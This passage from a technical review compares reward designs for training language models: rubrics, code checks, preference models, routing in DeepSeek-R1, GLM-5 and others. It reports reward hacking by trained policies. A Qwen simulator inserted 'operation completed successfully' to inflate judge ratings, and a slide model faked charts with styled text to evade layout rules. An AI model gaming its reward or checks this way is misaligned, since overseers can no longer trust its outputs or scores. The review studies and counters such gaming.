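| Direct scores in place of both | 55.4 | 58.8 | 58.8 |
| RewardAgent with the right check chosen in advance | 76.7 | 70.1 | 77.5 |

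Each check helped mainly with its own kind of error, and a direct score was a poor substitute. The router was a weak point, especially in the Llama version, which scored 52.9 on JudgeBench but 73.1 when the researchers chose the check themselves. The search engine slightly lowered the overall score, perhaps because it returned irrelevant material.

No arm used the checks without ArmoRM, so the table shows what the checks add to a preference score but not the reverse. Even with such an arm, these benchmarks would mostly miss improvements in tone or style.

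Peng and colleagues also used the Llama version to select training data. A 7-billion-parameter model that had only been trained to imitate examples wrote eight answers to each of 20,000 requests. The researchers used either ArmoRM or RewardAgent to pick the best and worst answers to each request, then trained the model on those pairs with DPO.

| Signal that picked the pairs | TriviaQA (facts) | IFEval (constraints) | MT-Bench (AI judge, out of 10) |
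|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 43.3 | 5.2 |
| ArmoRM | 51.6 | 52.7 | 6.0 |
| RewardAgent | 55.3 | 58.2 | 6.1 |

Training on ArmoRM's choices made the model worse at factual questions. Adding the checks reversed that loss and improved constraint-following without lowering chat quality. The benefit was less consistent when the pairs came from answers that other models had already written. With those pairs, training on RewardAgent's choices instead of ArmoRM's raised the TriviaQA score from 52.5 to 55.1 but lowered the MT-Bench score from 6.0 to 5.8. Here too, nobody trained a model on the checks alone.

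### A rubric written before the answers

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, set the criteria before the policy generates any responses. GPT-5 reads each request and writes a rubric of criteria weighted from 1 to 3. A Qwen model extracts the explicit constraints and turns them into Python checks. During training, another Qwen model scores each criterion as met (1), partly met (0.5) or unmet (0), and separately gives the whole answer a global score, rescaled to between 0 and 1.

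If $s_r$ is the weighted average over the rubric, $s_g$ the global score and $s_c$ the share of code checks passed, the reward is

$$R = \frac{s_r + s_c + \alpha s_g}{2+\alpha}$$

or $(s_r + \alpha s_g)/(1+\alpha)$ for requests without checkable constraints.

For the reply about the Moon landing, a rubric might give weight 3 to the correct date, 2 to a warm tone and 1 to a detail that would interest a child. A 90-word reply with the right date, a fairly warm tone and no such detail gets $s_r = (3 + 1 + 0)/6 = 0.67$. With a global score of 0.8 and $\alpha = 1$, its reward is 0.82. The same reply at 130 words would fail the code check and get 0.49. An overlong reply can still outscore one that meets the word limit. With full marks on everything else, it earns 0.67, while a reply of the right length that scores 0.4 on both the rubric and the global score earns 0.60.

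This reward uses no human preferences. An AI judge gives the global score, which covers the matters of taste that a preference reward model would usually score.

### The same components offline and online

Weng and colleagues tested the components offline, by ranking existing answers, and online, by training a 7-billion-parameter policy with reinforcement learning. The offline test was *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), whose 1,865 prompts cover factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, keeping to the topic, and questions with several valid answers. In most cases the scorer must find the one correct answer among four. Malik and colleagues designed the benchmark to test correctness rather than agreement with preferences, and labelled answers using code, AI judges, majority votes and manual checks.

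In the online test, all arms used the same prompts, settings and training budget:

| Reward | RewardBench 2 (offline) | IFEval after training | WritingBench after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Skywork preference reward model | 84.1 | 56.1 | 58.7 |
| Global score | 80.0 | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| Rubric | 77.0 | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and global score | 84.7 | 65.7 | 58.4 |
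| Rubric, global score and code | 85.1 | 69.2 | 59.3 |

Offline, combining the rubric with the global score beat the better single signal by 4.7 points. With a weaker judge, the rubric alone scored 72.2, the global score 66.3, and the two together 76.5. Some of this gain could come from averaging two noisy judgments. Averaging two global scores from the same judge would have tested this.

Adding the global score to the rubric also helped online, but by less. It gained 7.7 points offline, while online it raised the average over three benchmarks (the two in the table and a newer test of constraints, also called IFBench) only from 47.2 to 47.8. The training schedule may partly explain the smaller gain. Weng and colleagues lowered $\alpha$ steadily from 1 to 0 over 800 steps, roughly the whole run, because they expected answers to become more alike in overall quality. On requests without code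 checks, the global score's average weight was therefore only $1 - \ln 2$, or 31%. They didn't compare other schedules.

By contrast, code checks added 0.4 points offline but raised the online average from 47.8 to 49.9. To see why, the researchers took 100 prompts with explicit constraints, had a model write 16 answers to each, and scored every group ten times. With code checks, an answer's advantage changed sign between scorings 11.8% of the time, down from 18.6%, so the policy would get a more consistent training signal. Still, most of the online gain was on IFEval, which also uses code to test constraints. On WritingBench, where GPT-4.1 was the judge, code checks added 0.9 points.

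A rubric can also improve some qualities at the expense of others. Rubicon-Preview, which another team trained with rubrics, scored 8.6 points higher than its starting model on a chat benchmark but 2.7 points lower on IFEval. The three-part reward raised the same starting model's scores on both benchmarks, by 7.9 and 2.1 points respectively, though the training data differed.

For each of 150 prompts, three non-expert annotators compared answers from before and after training. By majority vote, the trained policy won 76 comparisons (51%), lost 13 and tied 61, which is an 85% win rate with ties excluded. This is good evidence that the training helped, but it doesn't show which component was responsible, because people judged only the complete system.

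### Why a better ranking need not train a better model

The Skywork reward model ranked answers nearly as well as the three-part reward, but the policy trained on it averaged only 44.2. Training on the Skywork model improved writing more than the rubric did, but on constraints it lowered the IFEval score by 1.0 points and raised the score on the newer test by 4.5. Nobody combined the Skywork model with the rubric or the code, which would have most directly tested a preference reward model with checks.

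Malik and colleagues found a similar gap. Across 113 reward models, RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers each model picked out of 16. But when they trained policies with PPO, reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced much worse ones, because they had started from a different model than the policy. This mismatch may also have hurt Skywork, since it was built on Llama and the policy on Qwen.

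One cause, which may also explain the BLEU results, is that benchmarks test reward models on other models' answers, while training applies them only to the policy's own. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that benchmark accuracy can therefore mislead. Malik and colleagues cite that paper's finding that the spread of a reward model's scores on the policy's answers also affects training. If the scores are nearly equal, the policy can learn slowly even when the reward model ranks the answers correctly.

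A ranking error can even help. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed a simplified policy in which an output's logit (which determines its probability) grows at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage (its reward minus the average reward). Suppose the best output has a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and the policy initially produces them 1%, 20% and 79% of the time. The average reward is −0.62. The best output's logit grows at $0.01 \times 1.62 = 0.016$ and the mediocre one's at $0.20 \times 1.42 = 0.284$, about 18 times as fast, so the policy can get stuck on the mediocre output for a long time. If the mediocre output is wrongly given a reward of −1, the rates become +0.020 and −0.004, and the policy moves straight towards the best output.

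Reward model accuracy was also a weak predictor of improvement in Shang and colleagues' experiments. They trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, using ArmoRM in place of human judges to measure improvement. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the language model's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even after they adjusted accuracy to ignore harmless errors.

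The same mechanism affects code checks. Both RewardAgent and Weng and colleagues average the checks, which gives partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on requests with two constraints, one much easier than the other. Giving half a point for each constraint could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only full success could teach it both. In other cases partial credit worked and all-or-nothing scoring failed, so the better choice depends on what the model being trained can already do.

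### RLBFF: yes-or-no judgements from human feedback

Of these projects, *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) draws most clearly on human feedback. It started from an NVIDIA dataset in which more than 7,000 people wrote comments on chatbot answers, with up to three people per answer. DeepSeek-V3 then extracted principles from every comment, such as "clarity" or "accuracy of information", each with a verdict of yes, no or partly and a supporting passage from the comment.

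The researchers discarded the "partly" verdicts and any principle whose supporting passage didn't plausibly come from the comment. They then kept a principle only if every other annotator of that answer had mentioned something close in meaning. This cut 1.2 million extracted principles to about 100,000, or 33,000 after merging those that matched across annotators. Three volunteers checked 126 examples, and their majority verdict agreed with the extraction on 88.9% of them.

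The reward model reads a conversation, an answer and a principle, and predicts whether the answer satisfies it. If $p$ is the probability it gives to "yes", the reward is approximately

$$r = \log p - \log(1-p)$$

so a probability of 0.5 earns 0, 0.9 earns 2.2 and 0.99 earns 4.6. The approach resembles OpenAI's safety rules, but with 1,414 principles drawn from people's comments instead of 21 propositions written by staff.

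Wang and colleagues compared this with a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on people's choices between the same answers. Both started from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The principle-based model scored 83.6 on RM-Bench and 76.3 on JudgeBench, against 78.5 and 68.9 for the Bradley-Terry model. Part of the lead depended on picking a suitable principle for each benchmark category, and the choices were sometimes odd, such as "ethical compliance" for JudgeBench's reasoning questions. With "accuracy of information" as the principle for every category, the principle-based model's scores fell to 81.9 and 70.9, still above the Bradley-Terry model's.

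The researchers then trained Qwen3-32B with GRPO on each kind of reward. AI judges scored the results:

| Training | Arena Hard v2 | WildBench | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0 | 67.6 | 9.38 |
| Bradley-Terry reward model | 47.5 | 67.4 | 9.45 |
| RLBFF | 55.6 | 70.3 | 9.50 |

The RLBFF policy did clearly better on the first two benchmarks, but the change from preferences to principles isn't the only possible reason. For this run, Wang and colleagues used a second RLBFF reward model, which reasons step by step before judging a response and was trained from Qwen3-32B, as was the policy. The Bradley-Terry reward model gives a score without reasoning and was trained from Llama. Training the reasoning model also took 512 node-hours, compared with 30 for the Bradley-Terry model. It would be fairer to compare two reasoning reward models trained from Qwen3-32B, one on the principles and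 one on the preference pairs.

RLBFF also doesn't test whether the two kinds of signal are complementary. It turns human feedback into yes-or-no judgments like a verifier's, but no experimental arm adds an actual verifier or combines the principles with the preference score. Both reward models are based on human opinions. An AI model converted people's comments into principles, and the trained reward models did all the scoring during fine-tuning.

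## How DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5 and similar models divide work between reward types

Most of the experiments so far scored each answer with two or more signals. Developers of large general-purpose models often choose the reward by the type of request instead. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, was trained this way, and several models from 2026 use a version of this approach. Their technical reports explain each design, but few measure what each reward contributes.

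### DeepSeek-R1: rules for reasoning, reward models for general requests

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, on mathematics, code and logic using only rule-based rewards. One rule checked the final answer or ran the code against tests, and the other, weighted equally, checked that the reasoning was between the required markers. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training.

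R1-Zero reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1 itself, DeepSeek therefore alternated imitation of examples with reinforcement learning, and the second reinforcement learning stage also covered general requests. The reward in that stage was

$$R = R_{\text{reasoning}} + R_{\text{general}} + R_{\text{language}}$$

where $R_{\text{reasoning}}$ is the rule-based reward, $R_{\text{general}}$ is a reward model's score plus a format reward, and $R_{\text{language}}$ is the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language. This looks like a sum of both signals, but the first two terms apply to different prompts. A reasoning prompt gets the rules. A general prompt gets a score from either a helpfulness model or a safety model, depending on which dataset it came from. Only the language term applies to both.

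DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers compared by DeepSeek-V3, an earlier language model. V3 judged each pair four times with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek averaged the verdicts and kept only pairs with a clear difference. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 scored 87.0 on RewardBench, a test of picking the better answer, about the same as the best version of GPT-4o. The helpfulness preferences therefore came from a competent AI rather than directly from people. DeepSeek trained the safety model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe.

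### Preference rewards in the last 400 steps

DeepSeek-R1's second reinforcement learning stage ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek added the general requests and preference rewards only for the last 400. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that more steps with the preference reward may lead to reward hacking. MusicRL's preference stage was also short and came last, for a similar reason.

The evidence is a plot from training with the helpfulness model, in which the reward rises while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a set of programming contest problems, falls. This fits reward hacking but doesn't prove it, because the helpfulness model learned only from non-reasoning questions and the policy may have lost a skill that the reward didn't cover. If people had compared early and late answers to general requests, as OpenAI's labelers did for summaries, and liked the later ones less, that would have been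 clear evidence of over-optimisation.

DeepSeek also tested the model before and after each reinforcement learning stage:

| Benchmark | Before first stage | After first stage (rules) | Before second stage | After second stage (rules, then preferences too) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (chat) | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
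| Codeforces rating | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |

The first stage improved mathematics and coding but had mixed effects on chat. The second raised the chat scores by 17 and 26 points. This is consistent with the two signals covering different qualities, but the table has no result from step 1,300, just before the preference rewards were added. The general prompts were added at the same time as those rewards, so their effects cannot be separated.

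The chat benchmarks aren't fully independent of the reward, because both rely on AI judges. DeepSeek also used Arena-Hard's prompt format to generate its preference pairs, so the policy was trained on a criterion close to the one that benchmark uses.

DeepSeek tested the language-consistency reward by training a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. Adding it kept the language consistent, left mathematics scores about the same and made coding slightly worse. DeepSeek kept the reward because it made the text more readable.

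GRPO can give the small language term a lot of influence. R1's training sampled 16 answers per question. If the policy solves a question 95% of the time, all 16 answers are correct in 44% of groups, and every answer in those groups gets the same accuracy reward. If the formats are all valid too, the language term alone determines the advantages, even when the answers' language scores differ by only a percentage point or two.

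### Routing by task and scoring one output twice

Routing sends each type of prompt to its own reward. With GRPO, this avoids most problems with mismatched scales, because the algorithm compares each answer only with others to the same prompt. For example, if one of four answers is correct, its advantage is +1.73. If four letters have preference scores of 4, 2, 1 and 1, the best letter's advantage is +1.63, and multiplying the scores by ten would not change it. The balance between the rewards depends mainly on how many prompts of each type the developer includes.

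The drawback of using only one type of reward for each task is that neither can correct the other's mistakes. A correct but garbled proof gets full reward from the automatic check, and a well-written letter can get a high human-feedback reward even if its dates are wrong. At best, training on letters might also make the policy's proofs clearer.

In an ablation of a routed system, an arm with only the verifier and its prompts lacks both the preference reward and the general prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of combining rewards. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a report on an NVIDIA model, found that training on 21 kinds of task together gave stable gains, while training on one kind at a time caused severe losses on other benchmarks. This is good evidence for mixing tasks, but it doesn't show that scoring the same answer with two rewards helps.

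Developers also have to decide which prompts a reward can score. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, left instruction-following and tool-using tasks out of its preference stage because the reward model couldn't reliably evaluate complex constraints. *AgentOmnia* (2026) uses a router that sends each attempt at a task to rules, a rubric or both, and converts each result to 0 or 1.

### STEP3-VL-10B: checkable tasks, then uncheckable ones

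The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes routing different tasks to different rewards. STEP3-VL-10B is a 10-billion-parameter model for images and text from the Chinese company StepFun, which first trained it for 600 iterations on tasks with known answers. When the task was to locate an object, the reward measured how close the model's box or point was to the correct one. For general visual questions, another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, compared STEP3-VL-10B's answer with the known one and could reject a correct answer that rested on faulty reasoning.

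The next 300 iterations used requests without a known answer. A generative reward model, which reasons in words before giving a score, compared each answer with one from a stronger model. StepFun calls this stage reinforcement learning from human feedback, but models wrote and judged the answers. A language model also marked many of the checkable tasks, so the difference between the two stages is whether the judge had a correct answer to compare with.

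After a short preference stage, StepFun returned to verifiable rewards for another 500 iterations, which taught the model to combine several attempts at a problem. This order differs from DeepSeek's, and not every developer accepts the general argument for ending on preferences.

StepFun didn't fully separate the reward types either. It scored answers to uncheckable requests for preference, but also penalised them for mixing languages and for unjustified confidence, and gave no reward to an answer with an invented citation. StepFun says the penalties should limit reward hacking and stabilise training, but its reward section includes no measurements of their effect.

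*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), which covers another StepFun model, makes the same split and does include an ablation, but only of a smaller component. An extra model checked the generative reward model's reasoning and penalised it for reaching the right preference by faulty logic. Over 200 training steps, this raised scores by 0.5% to 3% on every benchmark. The result is evidence for improving the preference signal, but not for combining it with a verifier.

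### GLM-5: three reward types and human-written answers

*GLM-5* (2026), from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes a model that went through three reinforcement learning stages in sequence, for reasoning, for tasks such as software engineering and web search, and for general requests. The reasoning stage used pass-or-fail rewards. The general stage blended three types, each with its own weakness:

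| Reward type | Strength, according to the GLM-5 team | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based functions | Precise and easy to interpret | Cover only what a fixed rule can express |
| Outcome reward models, which score the finished answer | Low variance and efficient training | The policy can exploit superficial patterns |
| Generative reward models, which evaluate the answer in words or scores | Harder to exploit | Scores vary more |

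The team argues that blending the three offsets the weaknesses of each. That is plausible, but the blend can also inherit those weaknesses. If the outcome reward model's scores vary most among answers to the same prompt, they will dominate the total, and the policy can still exploit them. The section on general training gives no weights or ablation, so the claim that the three types complement each other is a design rationale that has not been demonstrated there.

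The evidence that generative reward models resist exploitation is mixed. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies in which they generalised better than Bradley-Terry models. But *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that judges using a rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without one preferred the starting model. The gains were concentrated in criteria about whether something is present, such as completeness. Stronger checking of the rubric didn't prevent this when the rubric left out important faults.

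GLM-5's general stage also included answers written by human experts. The team calls them anchors for style and quality, and says that optimisation on model-written answers alone tends to produce verbose, formulaic text. It doesn't specify whether the policy imitated these answers or a reward model compared its outputs with them. In either case, people supplied example answers rather than preferences between pairs.

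*Right in the Right Way* (2026) trained a second network to distinguish human-written outputs from the policy's, and rewarded the policy both for solving the task and for passing as human. This improved style and other qualities that a verifier can't score, while keeping the accuracy gains from verifiable rewards. It also nearly eliminated reward hacking in a simple test. These results make GLM-5's use of human answers more credible, but they provide little evidence about the three-part blend.

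Because later stages can erode earlier skills, GLM-5's training ends with distillation, in which the final models from earlier stages act as teachers. For each token the policy writes, the advantage is

$$A = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}}{\pi_{\text{policy}}}$$

If the teacher gives a token probability 0.6 and the policy gives it 0.3, the token gets +0.69, the natural log of the ratio. The prompts come from each teacher's own training set, so the policy relearns reasoning from the reasoning model and general conversation from the general model.

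*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) takes the separation further by training specialist models with their own prompts and rewards. Distillation then replaces the stage that had mixed those prompts and rewards. DeepSeek also dropped the kind of reward model used in R1. Rules or tests still handle tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, the policy itself judges answers against rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves its judging too. DeepSeek reports better performance with only a small set of human annotations but gives no figures with that claim. A policy that judges its own answers may also miss errors it made when writing them.

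### Qwen-AgentWorld: nine parts rubric, one part rule

Alibaba's Qwen team used both signals on the same output. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that simulates software. Given a command, for instance, it predicts what a computer terminal would display. An AI judge rates each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. For a subset of the data, a program also checks whether the prediction is correct. The team puts both scores on a scale up to 25 and combines them 9 to 1. If these are weights on the two scores, the reward is

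$$R = 0.9 \times 5m + 0.1 \times 25v$$

where $m$ is the average rating and $v$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

The team calls the rule an "objective anchor" against reward hacking. The policy had learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully" into its predictions, which raised the judge's ratings without making the simulation more accurate. Under the formula, a prediction that fails the check loses 2.5 points, but an average rating 0.56 higher makes up for the loss, so the rule doesn't guarantee that a correct prediction scores higher than a wrong one.

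The rule can have more influence than its weight suggests. Suppose half the predictions for a prompt pass and the average ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3. After weighting, the rule contributes a standard deviation of 1.25 and the rubric 1.35, so they influence the advantages almost equally. On prompts without a checking program, however, the rule has no direct influence.

The Qwen team took two other measures against the self-praise. It told the judge to require exact matches where the correct output was predictable, and it hid the model's reasoning from the judge. The team doesn't report the measures' separate effects, but it did compare its combined reward with two other designs. Training was slow when a judge decided whether the new prediction or the starting model's was closer to the real output, and it barely progressed when a judge decided whether the prediction could have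 come from a real system. The team gives no figures for this comparison. It also doesn't include a run with the rubric alone, so the comparison doesn't show how much the rule contributed.

Policies can also learn to exploit rules, so the rules need maintenance during training. *CogEvol* (2026) trained a model to make slides, with a weight of 0.6 on an AI judge and 0.4 on layout rules. The rules went through five versions, each correcting something the policy had learned to exploit. At one point, the policy avoided the rules for charts by using styled text to fake charts.

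### An ablation on one output

Public reports often leave out the details needed to judge a model's mix of rewards. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that rubric use in models such as Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 is often only partly documented.

*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), on a model for companies' internal use, started with a verifier for instruction-following and tried several additions, including a stronger KL penalty, a length penalty, an AI judge's rating and a reward model's score. In the chosen design, the reward model penalises answers that satisfy the formal requirements but fall below a quality threshold. The threshold for each prompt is the average score of eight answers to that prompt from a much larger Qwen model.

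This threshold gave stronger and more consistent gains on ruIFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, than thresholds based on reference answers or on the policy's own starting model. The ablation therefore shows that changing how the reward model is used affects results, even with the same verifier. But ruIFEval mainly tests compliance that the verifier already rewards. Blind human comparisons of answers that all pass the verifier would show more directly whether the penalty improves their quality.
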